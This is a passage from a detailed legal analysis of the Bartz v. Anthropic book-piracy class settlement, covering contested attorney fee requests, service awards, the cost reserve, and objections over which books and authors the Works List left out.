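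In December, Alsup complained that this answer had not mentioned any plan to split fees or to ask for more money because of the additional firms. This seems fair, since he had asked class counsel to "explain fully". But the answer did indicate that the coordination firms might seek fees from the court, and "probably never" had not completely ruled that out.

### The December 23 memorandum

Alsup left the decision on fees to his successor, but he wrote that he wanted to "set the record straight" first.

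#### The multipliers

The fee petition presented the whole request as a fee to class counsel, with a single multiplier of 9.32. Alsup worked through the supporting declarations and found multipliers of about 11, 14 and 96 for the three other firms, compared with about 8 for class counsel. The firms he had refused to appoint would have received more, relative to their normal rates, than the firms he had appointed.

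He also found two smaller items. Class counsel planned to share $137,431.40 with Archstone Law Group and Slarskey LLC for work those firms had done as lawyers for the Textbook & Academic Authors Association. Samuel Issacharoff, a law professor at New York University, sought payment for his time, apparently without a multiplier. Fairmark Partners did not ask for a fee in the petition.

#### The suspected side deals

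Alsup was most concerned about why class counsel had agreed to such generous terms. The lawyers had a strong financial interest in keeping publishers in the class, because a large publisher could withdraw thousands of titles at once, and Anthropic could cancel the settlement if there were too many opt-outs.

He described two ways the fees could have served that purpose. The publishers' lawyers might pass some of their money on to publishers as a reward for staying, or class counsel might have promised the firms far more than their normal rates for using their influence with publishers and authors. He called the second possibility a "genuine danger". He also saw a high risk of "makework", meaning tasks that class counsel invented to justify the payments.

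Alsup presented these as risks and did not find that anyone had made such a deal. He had indirect evidence, which consisted of the multipliers, an agreement to divide all fees by fixed percentages, and the sparse answers he had received in September. These were good reasons to ask questions, but fixed percentages and high multipliers are also consistent with lawyers asking for too much.

#### The notice to the class

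The notice named the class's appointed lawyers and said they would seek a large fee, but it did not say that other firms would ask for another $75 million. This was a real omission, though it probably mattered less than Alsup suggested, because the notice had warned of fees as high as 25 percent of the fund and the combined request was for 20 percent.

He concluded that the three firms should receive nothing, even out of class counsel's fee. He also questioned whether class counsel had done their job properly if they had let unapproved firms do so much of it.

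#### The order to disclose

The memorandum ended with an order. Every firm that had sought fees had to file public declarations by noon on December 30, covering:

- any agreement to share fees from *Bartz*, or from any other class action involving the same parties or class members
- any proposal to share fees, including informal ones that nobody accepted
- any arrangement under which some class members would recover more than others.

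The firms had to give dates, terms and names for the agreements and proposals, and say which were in writing. Alsup also ordered them to preserve all related emails, messages and documents in case the court later wanted to see them.

He suggested that his successor consider asking an independent lawyer to investigate the fee petitions. He also recommended giving class members more time to opt out or object, so they could take the new information into account. Class counsel posted the memorandum and their declarations on the settlement website and asked for an extension of the opt-out deadline, which the court eventually moved to February 9, 2026.

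Maatman and Donoho, lawyers who write for the firm Duane Morris, called the order "as extraordinary as it is unique" in *California Federal Court Orders Disclosure Of Side Deals In Connection With Class Action Settlement*. They advised companies to look for side deals among the plaintiffs' lawyers before settling a class action. They read the order as showing that only appointed class counsel may be eligible for fees. That reading goes too far, because Alsup did not rule on the petition and the Ninth Circuit has said that other lawyers can sometimes be eligible.

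### Anthropic's opposition and the firms' declarations

Anthropic had objected to the $75 million six days before Alsup's memorandum. It called the sum "extraordinary", according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World, and the amount was the main point it disputed in its response to the fee motion. Lidgett (2025) reported in *Nonclass Attys' $75M Fee Request Too High, Anthropic Says*, for Law360, that the company saw "scant justification" for the request.

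All the firms filed declarations on December 30, which Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser summarized in their March 2026 reply brief. Each firm said it had no agreement to share fees with any party or absent class member. The only agreements to share fees from *Bartz* were for work done on *Bartz*.

If those statements are accurate, Alsup's suspicion that publishers would get some of the lawyers' money was mistaken. Even so, class counsel could have offered the firms too much in exchange for their influence.

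### The case for paying the firms

The best reason for involving separate lawyers was that authors and publishers had conflicting interests. Class counsel, Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser, said in their *Supplemental Brief in Support of Motion for Preliminary Approval of Class Settlement* (2025) that most books on the Works List had both a legal and a beneficial owner, typically a publisher and an author. Any increase in one owner's share reduces the other's. Class counsel represented both kinds of owner, but none of the class representatives was a publisher. Nelson told Alsup that he had wanted to make sure publishers were "in the tent".

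Alsup had replied in September that class counsel represented both authors and publishers and would normally do this work themselves. He described their duty correctly, but that duty does not remove the conflict. A judge can address such a conflict by dividing the class into subclasses and appointing separate lawyers for each. The three firms never filed a motion for appointment, which would have let Alsup vet them before they did the work. He wrote that he would have denied it, so they may have had little to gain by asking.

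Class counsel's March brief also describes substantial work by the firms. Cowan DeBaets advised on fair use during the summary judgment dispute and on copyright ownership when Anthropic opposed class certification. It later helped prepare the Works List and the plan for dividing the money, and assisted authors with their claims. Edelson and Oppenheim + Zebrak worked on the Works List, found publishers to testify at trial and prepared them. They also helped with expert witnesses and helped secure the settlement. Class counsel stressed that the two firms had not sought a role in the case and had joined because class counsel wanted the publishing industry involved.

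The brief also corrects a mistake in Alsup's memorandum. He had written that Cowan DeBaets did not formally appear in the case until the day before the first settlement hearing. The court had allowed Scott Sholder, a partner at the firm, to appear in September 2024, less than a month after the suit began, and had also let the publishers' lawyers appear. Permission to appear is different from appointment to represent a class, but the earlier date makes the firm look much less like a latecomer.

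Class counsel relied on two appeals court decisions:

- In the Volkswagen diesel emissions litigation, the Ninth Circuit wrote in 2019 that "even non-class counsel can be entitled to attorneys' fees".
- In *Arkin v. Pressman* (2022), the Eleventh Circuit said that such lawyers can generally receive part of a common fund if they provide a "substantial and independent benefit to the class" that helps to obtain or improve the fund.

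These cases show that a firm can receive a fee without being appointed, but they are less helpful on whether these particular firms earned one. In the Volkswagen case, the Ninth Circuit upheld the denial of fees because the lawyers' work had not benefited the class. The word "independent" in *Arkin* may also be a problem for firms that worked at class counsel's request on tasks that class counsel could have done.

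Cowan DeBaets seems to have the strongest claim of the three. It worked on important legal questions before the court appointed anyone to represent the class. Edelson and Oppenheim + Zebrak joined less than six weeks before the parties signed the term sheet, though their work with publishers may have been harder for class counsel to replace.

None of these arguments comes close to justifying $75 million. Based on the petition's figures, the additional lawyers' time, including work still to come, was worth about $5.1 million at their normal rates. The three firms requested nearly 15 times that amount. The same time would have been worth about $19 million with the 3.75 multiplier that Martínez-Olguín later gave class counsel.

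### The request fails

Class counsel dropped the $75 million request on March 19, 2026, when they reduced their own fee request. PYMNTS, a payments news site, citing Reuters, reported that they were no longer contesting the court's resistance to paying the other firms. But their brief set out the arguments for payment so that "their position is preserved", which usually means keeping an issue available for appeal.

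In a footnote to her July order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Martínez-Olguín awarded nothing to lawyers the court had not appointed, "for the reasons previously explained" in Alsup's memorandum. She also overruled as moot any objections to paying them.

She also refused to reimburse $340,000 that non-appointed lawyers had contributed to a shared fund for the costs of the lawsuit. Class counsel had included that amount in a request for $2,975,197.46 in expenses. She approved the remaining $2,635,197.46, which covered experts, discovery, mediation and similar costs.

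Refusing to reimburse the $340,000 is harder to justify than refusing fees. Alsup's memorandum was mostly about large profits, duplicated work and the influence that fees might buy, and repaying money already spent on the case raises those problems much less. Martínez-Olguín gave no separate reason for treating this contribution differently from class counsel's expenses. The amount is small for the class, about 76 cents per claimed book.

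Her footnote on fees is also very short for a decision about $75 million. In it, she did not discuss the Volkswagen decision or the error about when Cowan DeBaets had appeared. She had less reason to write at length because class counsel were no longer asking her to pay the firms, but the firms could argue about these omissions on appeal.

### The appeals to the Ninth Circuit

Edelson and Oppenheim + Zebrak filed a joint notice of appeal shortly before the August 19 deadline. Cader (2026), in *Attorneys In Anthropic Settlement File Appeal Over Fee-Sharing*, pointed out that the notice was ambiguous. The notice covered the whole judgment and "all prior orders encompassed in that decision", but the firms said they intended to focus on the fee order.

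Cowan DeBaets filed a separate, narrower notice. According to Writer Beware, the firm is challenging the order only as it applies to itself and is not seeking to change the total fee award. The novelist Courtney Milan, whom Writer Beware cites, thought this probably meant that the firm would ask for part of the $101.6 million that class counsel had received.

*Firms Appeal Attorney Fee Portion Of $1.5B Copyright Settlement With Anthropic* (Mealey's, 2026) described both appeals as limited to fees. Class counsel and Anthropic took the same view in September, so the appeals did not delay payments to class members.

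The two appeals could affect the class differently. If Cowan DeBaets wins a share of the existing award, the money should come from class counsel. This is awkward for class counsel, who argued for paying the firm when its fee would have been in addition to theirs.

Edelson and Oppenheim + Zebrak have made no similar public promise not to increase total fees. They could seek part of class counsel's award or an additional payment from the settlement fund. Each additional $10 million taken from the fund would reduce payments by about $22 per claimed book. In their September *Status Report*, class counsel said that Anthropic's last payment would be more than enough to cover any reserve the appeals might require.

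The firms may struggle to win. Appeals courts generally give trial judges a lot of discretion over fees, and Alsup had warned the firms early that they would probably not be paid. Their best chance may be to persuade the Ninth Circuit that Martínez-Olguín did not explain her decision well enough and should reconsider it. She could still award them no fee after doing so.

Both appeals appear to be pending as of early December 2026, since no ruling on either has been reported. The firms filed them less than four months earlier, and the Ninth Circuit often takes a year or more to decide a civil case.

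## Payments to the lead plaintiffs and money held back for costs

Besides their fee, class counsel asked for three smaller amounts from the fund: service awards for the class representatives, repayment of what the lawyers had spent on the lawsuit, and a reserve for later costs. Martínez-Olguín cut the service awards by 70 percent. She allowed the whole reserve, but nobody can spend any of it without her approval.

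The last column of the table divides each amount she allowed by the 449,731 claimed books.

| Item | Requested | Allowed | Cost per claimed book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service awards | $150,000 | $45,000 | $0.10 |
| Past litigation expenses | $2,975,197.46 | $2,635,197.46 | $5.86 |
| Cost reserve | $18,220,000 | $18,220,000 | $40.51 |

The service awards are far too small to affect anyone's payment, but judges look at them closely because such awards can give the lead plaintiffs different interests from the rest of the class.

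### Arguments for service awards

Class representatives hand over documents, answer the other side's questions under oath and are publicly named in the lawsuit. Without an award, they would get the same amount per book as an author who only filled in a claim form, so most people would do better to wait for somebody else to sue.

The leading Ninth Circuit decision, *Rodriguez v. West Publishing* (2009), describes such awards as "fairly typical" in class actions. Martínez-Olguín relied on it in the final approval order and listed three purposes it gives for the awards: paying representatives for their work, making up for financial or reputational risk, and recognizing their willingness to enforce the law on other people's behalf.

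### Arguments against them

The main worry is that a representative who expects a large award may accept a poor deal for everyone else. In *Rodriguez*, for example, an antitrust case about bar exam preparation courses, five of the seven representatives had agreements with their lawyers about the awards the lawyers would request. The amount rose with the size of the settlement, from $10,000 to a maximum of $75,000 once the settlement reached $10 million. The case settled for $49 million, but beyond $10 million, holding out for more would have helped the class without raising the representatives' awards.

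The Ninth Circuit held that these agreements created a conflict of interest, but it let the settlement stand because the other two representatives had no such agreement. The court therefore accepts awards that lawyers request after a settlement but is much more suspicious of awards they promise in advance.

The Ninth Circuit was stricter in *Radcliffe v. Experian* (2013), where it reversed the approval of a settlement that offered representatives $5,000 each on the condition that they supported the deal. Many class members stood to receive about $26.

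The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, went much further in *Johnson v. NPAS Solutions* (2020). A man had sued a debt collector over automated phone calls, and the trial judge approved a $6,000 award for him. The appeals court struck down the award and held that representatives cannot receive this kind of payment in any amount.

The Eleventh Circuit relied on two Supreme Court decisions from the 1880s. In the earlier one, *Trustees v. Greenough*, a bondholder had spent years suing to protect a fund that he shared with other investors. The Supreme Court let him recover his legal costs from the fund, but not his personal expenses or a salary for his time. The appeals court reasoned that a modern service award is partly a salary of this kind and partly a bounty for bringing a lawsuit.

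The argument from precedent is fairly strong, since the Supreme Court has never overruled *Greenough*. But someone has to represent the class, and the Eleventh Circuit's rule leaves that person unpaid however much work the case involves. Several other appeals courts have declined to follow it. The Ninth Circuit rejected the same argument in 2022, in a case about slowed-down iPhones, so Martínez-Olguín could not have adopted the Eleventh Circuit's rule. She did not mention *Johnson* in her order.

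### The risk of a conflict in *Bartz*

The *Bartz* settlement agreement did not promise the representatives any particular award. The settlement also did not depend on the awards. Class counsel's *Status Report* notes that the agreement lets the settlement take effect even if someone appeals them. These terms avoid the worst features of the arrangements in *Rodriguez* and *Radcliffe*.

The representatives could still expect about $18,700 in total for their six pirated books, based on the headline figure of $3,109 per book and before any split with publishers. The requested awards totaled $150,000.

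A representative who loses at trial gets no award, so the prospect of an award is a reason to settle. The three representatives also had little financial reason to hold out for more, because an extra $1,000 per book would have brought them at most $6,000 in total, compared with about $480 million for the class. There is no evidence that they thought this way, and Martínez-Olguín found that they had represented the class adequately.

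### The request for $50,000 each

Class counsel asked for $50,000 for each of the three representatives, about 16 times the headline payment for one book. In their March brief, Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser argued that the representatives had done more than the usual work of answering discovery requests, sitting for depositions and attending hearings. The firms said the representatives had also checked the method for compiling the Works List, suggested edits to make the claim form clearer, and examined whether the plan for dividing the money was fair.

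The lawyers had described the representatives' role in similar terms before the fee dispute began. Lieff Cabraser's *Class Plaintiffs File Proposed Plan for Notice and Distribution Phase* (2025), a September press release, credited all three with "extensive, hands-on participation" in the plan. The release is the firm's own publicity, but the representatives also filed sworn declarations about their work.

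The brief also stressed that the representatives were the first plaintiffs to win large-scale relief for copyright owners "in the age of AI". That describes the result reasonably, but it is a weaker argument for an award, because the lawyers devised the legal strategy and the representatives would have done much the same work in a less historic case.

When Martínez-Olguín questioned the awards at the May hearing, class counsel cited the case's visibility, the representatives' work and the lack of objections to the awards, according to Authors Alliance.

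The last point was accurate, since neither Anthropic nor any objector had opposed the awards. The judge raised the issue on her own. But the lack of opposition is little evidence of whether class members thought $50,000 was reasonable, because the full request would have cost about 33 cents per claimed book, too little to justify writing to a federal court.

Class counsel also cited one class member, Larson, as supporting the awards. Larson wrote that the lead plaintiffs should be entitled to $50,000 because their cases "serve as examples for the class". In the rest of the sentence, which Martínez-Olguín quoted in a footnote, Larson pointed out that other class members would receive only $3,000. Larson was also among the objectors who thought the settlement was too small. Martínez-Olguín described this as support "in part", which seems fair.

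### Why she cut the awards to $15,000

The closest precedent that class counsel cited from the same district was *High-Tech Employee*, in which the judge approved awards of $80,000 and $120,000. Class counsel argued that awards of this size were in line with those in other very large settlements.

Martínez-Olguín said that case was different because its representatives had "risked significant workplace retaliation". A future employer in the technology industry might well have held the lawsuit against them. She found no evidence of a similar risk in *Bartz*.

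This distinction is convincing. Bartz, Graeber and Johnson write books for a living and do not depend on AI companies for work. They may have faced unwelcome attention, but publicity usually threatens a writer's career less than a reputation for suing employers threatens an engineer's.

The lawyers had also cited *College Athlete NIL*, where representatives received $125,000 each. Martínez-Olguín discussed that case when she set the lawyers' fee, but not when she set the service awards. This part of her order would have been stronger if she had briefly explained why the case did not justify $50,000.

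She called the request "unreasonable" but still thought that the representatives deserved something. Her order lists the work that they had documented:

- They reviewed court filings and responded to extensive discovery requests.
- They prepared for depositions and gave evidence at them.
- They traveled to San Francisco for several hearings.
- They took a large part in negotiating the settlement, including the plan for dividing the money.
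- They edited the notice and the claim form.
- They spoke to other authors and interested groups about the settlement.

She wrote that all three had treated their responsibilities to the class "as their jobs", and awarded each of them $15,000.

The $15,000 award is still generous for the Northern District of California, where judges often treat about $5,000 as presumptively reasonable. It is also nearly five times the headline payment for one book. But it is not much for work that she compared to a job, in a case that had lasted a year before the parties settled.

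She explained why the request was too high better than she justified her own figure, as with the 3.75 multiplier for the lawyers. She did not state how many hours the representatives had worked or calculate an hourly rate, and her reasoning would have supported an award of $10,000 or $20,000 equally well. Her choice of figure mattered to the three representatives, but the total cut of $105,000 saved the class only about 23 cents per claimed book.

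### Expenses the lawyers had already paid

Martínez-Olguín allowed all the past expenses except the $340,000 contributed by firms without an appointment, for a total of $2,635,197.46. She reasoned that lawyers typically bill such costs to clients who pay by the hour.

Class counsel recover expenses, such as payments to experts, separately from their fee and without a multiplier, so they have less to gain from running up expenses than from adding hours. They also risked losing the money if the case failed, which gave them a reason to spend carefully.

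Werner objected to the expenses and wanted the lawyers to receive less because the settlement papers had no instructions for filing documents electronically. Smith argued that the lawyers should forfeit their expenses if the Works List contained any errors. Neither objection had much to do with whether the amounts were reasonable.

### The cost reserve

The reserve pays for running the settlement, work that continues long after a judge approves it. Class counsel estimated that JND, the settlement administrator, would cost $15 million, or about $25 for each of the 594,945 people and organizations it had tried to notify. The remaining $3.2 million is for other expenses, including the special master.

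Lawyers ordinarily pay a bill first and then ask the judge to let them recover the money, so she can see what they bought and how much it cost. With a reserve, the judge sets money aside based on an estimate of the costs. This protects the administrator and the lawyers from finding the fund empty when the last bills arrive. But unless the judge imposes further conditions, they can spend the reserve without showing her the bills.

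Martínez-Olguín questioned the reserve at the hearing and seemed skeptical about money being administered outside the court's view, Authors Alliance reported. Class counsel referred her to a more detailed breakdown in their March filings. They said that the reserve was capped at $15 million, that most of it would go to ongoing administration, and that anything left over would return to the class.

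That answer addressed what would happen to unspent money but did less to show how she could check class counsel's spending. Their March brief was also somewhat unclear about what the $15 million was for. In one passage they wrote that it would pay JND to complete the notice program, and in another they called it a budget for settlement administration. They also wrote that they had already been advancing these costs, so part of the reserve for "future" expenses was probably for bills they had already paid.

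One objector, Golomski, had challenged the reserve. Class counsel replied that JND's budget accounted for most of it. Martínez-Olguín overruled the objection because Golomski did not explain why any of the expected costs were unreasonable.

She supported the size of the reserve by citing *Anthem*, a data breach case in which administration cost $23 million, or 20 percent of a $115 million settlement. The *Bartz* reserve is only 1.2 percent of the fund, but the comparison is less reassuring than it looks because that percentage is low mainly due to the fund's size. Administration in *Anthem* cost about 29 cents for each of the nearly 79 million people affected by the breach. *Bartz* claims do take more work, since several people may own rights in one book and the administrator may have to examine their contracts.

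#### Her conditions on spending it

Martínez-Olguín approved the full $18,220,000 but ordered that "no expenses shall be paid from the cost reserve without prior Court approval". Each request must include:

- a detailed breakdown of the costs that class counsel want to recover
- the reason for each cost and its purpose
- a statement that the costs were reasonable for this kind of work, with declarations or earlier cases for comparison.

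The first condition refers to costs that "have been incurred", so the reserve now works much like reimbursement. Class counsel or JND must first do the work or pay the bill, then persuade the judge that the amount was reasonable. The difference from ordinary reimbursement is that they know the money will still be there.

This seems a sensible compromise. Refusing any reserve would have saved the class nothing if the administrator's bills turned out to be reasonable, and it could have made the later stages of the settlement harder to pay for. The conditions add some paperwork and may delay payments to JND, but these drawbacks are minor given that the reserve is nearly seven times the expenses she had already reviewed.

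In September, class counsel planned to subtract the whole reserve from the first distribution to class members, along with the full service awards and past expenses, but to take only 70 percent of their fee at that stage. They also said they would file a separate motion for permission to pay costs from the reserve. If a quarter of the reserve proves unnecessary, about $10 per claimed book will be left for the class.

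## Which books and authors were left out

Anthropic downloaded about seven million files from LibGen and PiLiMi, but the settlement pays only for the 482,460 books on the Works List. In the final approval order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Martínez-Olguín named 29 people and companies who had objected to the list or to the class definition. She overruled all their objections, mainly because the settlement does not affect the claims of anyone outside the class.

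### The conditions a book had to meet

The class consists of the legal and beneficial owners of the listed books, each of which had to meet four conditions. Alsup gave most of the reasons for these conditions in his July 2025 certification order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

| Condition | Main reason | Examples of what it left out |
|---|---|---|
| It was in the version of LibGen or PiLiMi that Anthropic downloaded | The certified claim concerned only these downloads | Books found only in Books3, and books that the pirate sites added later |
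| It had an ISBN or an ASIN | The number helps to connect a file to a copyright registration | Journal articles and some older books |
| Someone registered it within five years of first publication | Courts presume that the facts in such a certificate are correct | Older books registered late |
| Someone registered it before the download, or within three months of first publication | The owner can choose statutory damages | Unregistered books, and most books registered after the download |

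An ISBN identifies a particular edition of a book, and publishers have used ISBNs since 1970. An ASIN is Amazon's own product number, which a self-published ebook may have instead. Either number can be used to look up a pirated file in commercial book databases and then find the book's copyright registration. A title and an author's name are less reliable, since several editions of the same classic can be separate copyrighted works.

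The last condition most affects what a claim is worth. Under section 412 of the Copyright Act, an owner generally cannot get statutory damages or lawyers' fees for an infringement that began before registration. The three-month exception protects new books copied before the owner has had time to register them. For example, a 2020 novel that Anthropic took from LibGen in June 2021 would qualify if the publisher had registered it in March 2021, but not if the publisher had waited until September.

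The Association of American Publishers told its members that any book published or registered after July 2022 was definitely outside the class, and that the cutoff for some books was June 2021. This guidance is useful but slightly too strict, because a book published in June 2022, downloaded in July and registered in August would still meet the three-month condition.

Alsup also thought that limiting the class to owners of books registered on time would prevent a conflict between its members. Owners who can claim at least $750 per book without proving a loss have different interests from owners who must prove one. He cited *In re Literary Works*, a 2011 case about freelance articles in electronic databases. The appeals court rejected that settlement because the same representatives had bargained for owners of both registered and unregistered works, and the unregistered works had received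 worse terms.

That case also suggests that a settlement could include unregistered books by giving their owners separate representatives and probably a lower payment. This approach would have made the *Bartz* settlement harder to negotiate, and Anthropic had little reason to pay much for claims worth far less in court.

### From seven million files to 482,460 books

Duplication explains some of the difference. Johnson's *The Feather Thief*, for example, appeared once in the LibGen files and twice in the PiLiMi files. Anthropic had tried to avoid duplicates by taking only the PiLiMi files it did not already have from LibGen, but both sides agreed that popular titles still overlapped. When Anthropic's expert looked for 82 popular titles, he found at least 65 of them in each of the three pirated collections.

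Alsup told the plaintiffs to list each book's title, author, publisher, registration number and ISBN or ASIN, along with the author and owner named in the registration. They had to leave out empty files and correct any titles that were wrong in the pirate catalogs. Only books with complete information could stay on the list.

Class counsel say in their *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* that they and their experts spent thousands of hours matching data from several sources. Each registration number appears on the finished list only once, so 482,460 is a count of registrations. If an entry's ISBN and registration number belong to different books, the settlement covers the book with that registration number.

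The lawyers' description of this work does not give the number of files they dropped at each step. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) attributes most of the reduction to foreign books and books without a U.S. registration. That is plausible, since registration is less common abroad, but the class definition does not exclude foreign authors as such. For instance, the Mexican novelist Laura Esquivel was a class member until the judge let her opt out.

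### Books that a publisher never registered

Many authors learned from the settlement that their publishers had never registered their books, sometimes despite a contract that required it. Stacy Werner, a lawyer who has written seven books, raised the problem at the May hearing. She also argued that independent authors and publishers received too little consideration in the settlement, according to Authors Alliance.

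Class counsel replied that people with unlisted books had no standing to object and that registration was essential to the class definition Alsup had ordered. Martínez-Olguín agreed on both points and relied on Alsup's reasons for requiring registration.

This answer explains why the class could not easily include unregistered books, but it does not help an author whose publisher broke a promise. Registering the book now would not help either, because the registration would still come after the download.

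Macmillan told authors and agents who asked about unregistered books that "this was largely our mistake", according to a Publishers Lunch report quoted by Writer Beware. The company promised to pay authors what they would have received if the settlement had covered their books. For a trade book with the usual even split, that would be about $1,530 before interest.

Macmillan still has to work out which of its unregistered books Anthropic downloaded. That may be difficult, since only the LibGen data is publicly available. As of April 2026, Writer Beware knew of no other publisher that had made a similar promise.

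Authors at other publishers could try to recover the money by suing for breach of contract, if their contracts required the publisher to register the copyright. Suing over a single book would probably cost more than the author could win, so most of these authors will depend on the publisher's goodwill or on pressure from agents and authors' groups.

### Several books under one registration

Victoria Pinder, the novelist who had registered her books as a group, objected that they earned only one share of the settlement between them.

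The number of books at stake is unclear. According to Authors Alliance, Pinder referred in her written reply to more than 40 novels under a single registration, but the group's account of the hearing mentions four works on the Works List under one number. At about $3,063 per share, four shares would be worth about $12,250 and 40 shares about $122,500.

Pinder said that when she raised the problem with class counsel, they told her separate payments could be a "windfall". In their April draft ruling, the *[Proposed] Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), they answered that authors can register books individually. They also called her objection invalid because she had submitted it two months late and had not sent it to the court.

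Martínez-Olguín overruled the objection without using either argument. She treated it as a request to add books to the list, which she rejected because "only works included on the Works List are in the Class".

That reasoning does not fit Pinder's situation well. She already had a listed registration, so she was not asking to join the class. Her complaint was about how many books that registration represented.

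It is also unclear whether she keeps her claims over her other books. If the listed "work" is only one novel, she does, and she can sue Anthropic separately. But class counsel define a listed work by its registration number, and hers covers all the books in the group. On that reading, she may have given up her claims over all of them for a single payment. Alsup had wanted the list to prevent this kind of doubt, which Martínez-Olguín could have resolved with a brief clarification.

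A better argument for paying one share was that the Copyright Act treats all the parts of a compilation as one work for statutory damages. Anthropic might have argued at trial that this rule applied to books registered together. Pinder could have answered that she had published each novel separately, with its own ISBN or ASIN. Neither the draft nor the final order addresses this question.

### Pen names and missing titles

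Some of the books Matthew Chase published under a pseudonym were missing from the list. He argued that the method used to compile it did not work for authors who had followed the Copyright Office's practice on pen names, and that it disadvantaged self-published authors whose names did not neatly match the records.

Natasha Grace said that books she had registered as a group were missing. She asked the judge to consider a process for authors to submit titles that the lawyers had wrongly left out.

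Class counsel gave both of them essentially the same answer, that the settlement did not apply to books that were not on the list, so their author had no standing to object to the omission. Martínez-Olguín adopted that answer for all such books and did not discuss pseudonyms separately.

These complaints seem stronger than those about unregistered books. If Chase's or Grace's books met all four conditions, an error in matching records left them out, while other class members with equally good claims received about $3,000. Class counsel could have checked the books' registrations individually. Neither the motion nor the final order states whether the books qualified.

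Such errors were harder to correct because the parties had settled on the list by late September 2025, before the direct notices went out. Many authors could not check it for their books until it was final.

A process like the one Grace wanted would not have been very expensive. The settlement could have covered 17,540 more books before Anthropic owed anything extra. Even if lawyers had added that many and the owners had claimed them all, each existing share would have fallen by only about $115. But Martínez-Olguín could have obtained such a process only by withholding approval until the parties agreed, which would have delayed payment for everyone else.

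Alisa Smith found two of her works in *The Atlantic*'s searchable database of LibGen books and argued that they belonged on the settlement list. Class counsel replied that the magazine had used LibGen's records from 2025, while Anthropic had downloaded nothing from the site after July 2021. A book in the database may therefore have been correctly left off the list because it reached LibGen too late, or because it fails one of the registration conditions. Smith's evidence did not establish whether her books qualified.

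### Foreign publishers

Eight Italian publishers, including Garzanti, Longanesi and Newton Compton, were among those who objected to the registration condition. According to class counsel's summary, these objectors argued that the condition was unfair to foreign and non-English authors, whose works can have copyright protection without registration.

Bishop, the law professor who had asked the judge to withhold approval, made a similar argument. She pointed out that owners of foreign works can sue in the United States without registering them first, and that the condition could have excluded more than two million works, according to Authors Alliance.

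She was correct about the right to sue, but foreign works are still not equivalent to the books on the list. Section 412 has no exception for them, so their owners need a timely registration to get statutory damages.

In their draft ruling, class counsel wrote that the definition "does not exclude" foreign publishers because anyone can register. That is true in principle, but a publisher in Milan had no particular reason to register its Italian books in the United States before Anthropic downloaded them. Instead of repeating counsel's argument, Martínez-Olguín relied on standing and on the practical reasons for requiring a registration and an ISBN or ASIN.

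Adding the two million works in Bishop's estimate would also have raised the settlement by roughly $6 billion, at the agreed $3,000 for each extra book. Anthropic would almost certainly have preferred to go to trial or negotiate a much lower price per book.

### Federal employees

The class definition also excludes some people regardless of what they wrote, including Anthropic's directors, officers and employees, the district court's staff, and the "personnel of federal agencies".

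Amy Schapiro asked for an exception for federal employees whose books are unrelated to their jobs. Class counsel were unusually sympathetic. They said they had never asked for the exclusion and that Alsup might not have meant it to apply to such authors, but that they could not change his definition.

Martínez-Olguín overruled the objection along with the requests to add books to the list. Treating them together again seems to misunderstand the objection, because the exclusion applies to people, not books. A federal employee's novel could be on the Works List, and its publisher entitled to a share, while the author remains outside the class.

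Such an author would seem to keep a claim over the novel and, if it was registered in time, could seek statutory damages. But the Act generally allows one statutory award per work, so Anthropic might argue that its payment for the novel should count against any new award. The order does not explain how that payment would affect a new award.

### Objections from people outside the class

Martínez-Olguín struck the objections from people outside the class because courts in the district read Rule 23(e) as letting only class members object to a settlement. Class counsel explained in their motion that the settlement does not injure the owners of unlisted books because the release does not cover those books.

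There is a good reason to bar owners outside the class from objecting. They give up no rights in the deal, and letting them block it would give them leverage over people who have a claim to the money. The rule can still look circular, because it prevents people from objecting that the definition wrongly excludes them.

The Works List also protects the owners of books left off it. In his October 2025 opinion for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Alsup limited the class to listed books. If the class were defined only by the four conditions, the owner of a qualifying book missing from the list might never receive a notice and could still lose the claim.

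Martínez-Olguín relied on this when she wrote that claims over unlisted books are "preserved and unaffected by the Settlement", even if the books appear to meet the other conditions. For authors whose books were left out, keeping their claims is much better than losing them without payment. But they keep only whatever claims they already had, and for most of them those are worth far less than a share of the settlement.

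### What an outside claim is worth

The main difference is whether the owner registered in time. The table assumes that Anthropic downloaded the book and that the owner still has time to sue.

| Book outside the settlement | Statutory damages available? | Registration needed before suing? |
|---|---|---|
| Registered in time but missing from the list | Yes | Already done |
| Registered too late | No | Already done |
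| Unregistered U.S. book | No | Yes |
| Unregistered foreign book | No | No |

The owner of a book that was registered on time but is missing from the list can seek up to $150,000, and perhaps lawyers' fees. That might make an individual lawsuit worthwhile, and some authors who opted out have sued over their books. The owner would still have to prove that Anthropic downloaded the book, which owners of listed books did not have to do.

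Owners without a timely registration must prove their actual losses or Anthropic's profits from the infringement. At the September 2025 hearing, Alsup said damages could be as low as "$1 or $5 or $10" per book, since Anthropic could lawfully have bought a used copy and scanned it. That is below the lowest statutory award, but it may be close to what an owner who cannot choose statutory damages could recover.

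In the certification order, Alsup mentioned other possible measures of the loss, such as a standard price for all books, different prices by subject or the ordinary retail price. Most of these would probably still produce a small sum for one book. Anthropic's profits are much larger, but an author would have to connect some of them to the pirated copy. That would be especially hard if Anthropic is right that it did not train any commercial model on the LibGen or PiLiMi files.

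A new class action could combine many small claims, but it would have no minimum award per book. The lawyers would need another way to calculate losses for a very large number of books, and would have less to gain.

The Copyright Act also limits the time to sue to three years after a claim arises. That period has already ended if it is counted from the downloads in June 2021 and July 2022. But the Ninth Circuit generally counts from when the owner discovered the infringement or reasonably should have discovered it. Alsup's fair use ruling described the downloads publicly in June 2025, so an owner who had no earlier reason to know about them might have until about June 2028.

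A pending class action can pause the time limit for suing for people in the proposed class. This might help an author whose qualifying book was left off the list, at least for the period before the parties finalized the list. It probably does not help owners of unregistered books if the plaintiffs never proposed to represent them. Martínez-Olguín did not discuss the time limit in her order, and preserving a claim does not extend the time to sue.

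## Whether about $3,000 a book was enough

Most owners of unlisted books had weak claims, but owners of listed books could have asked a jury for up to $150,000 a book. In her final approval order, Judge Martínez-Olguín of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California named 20 objectors who thought the $1.5 billion settlement was too small, and overruled them all.

### The case for a larger payment

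Class counsel's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* sorts these objections into two kinds. Some people thought the total was too low compared with what Anthropic had gained, or too low to deter a company of its size. Others thought the payment per book was too low compared with the statutory maximum or the harm to authors.

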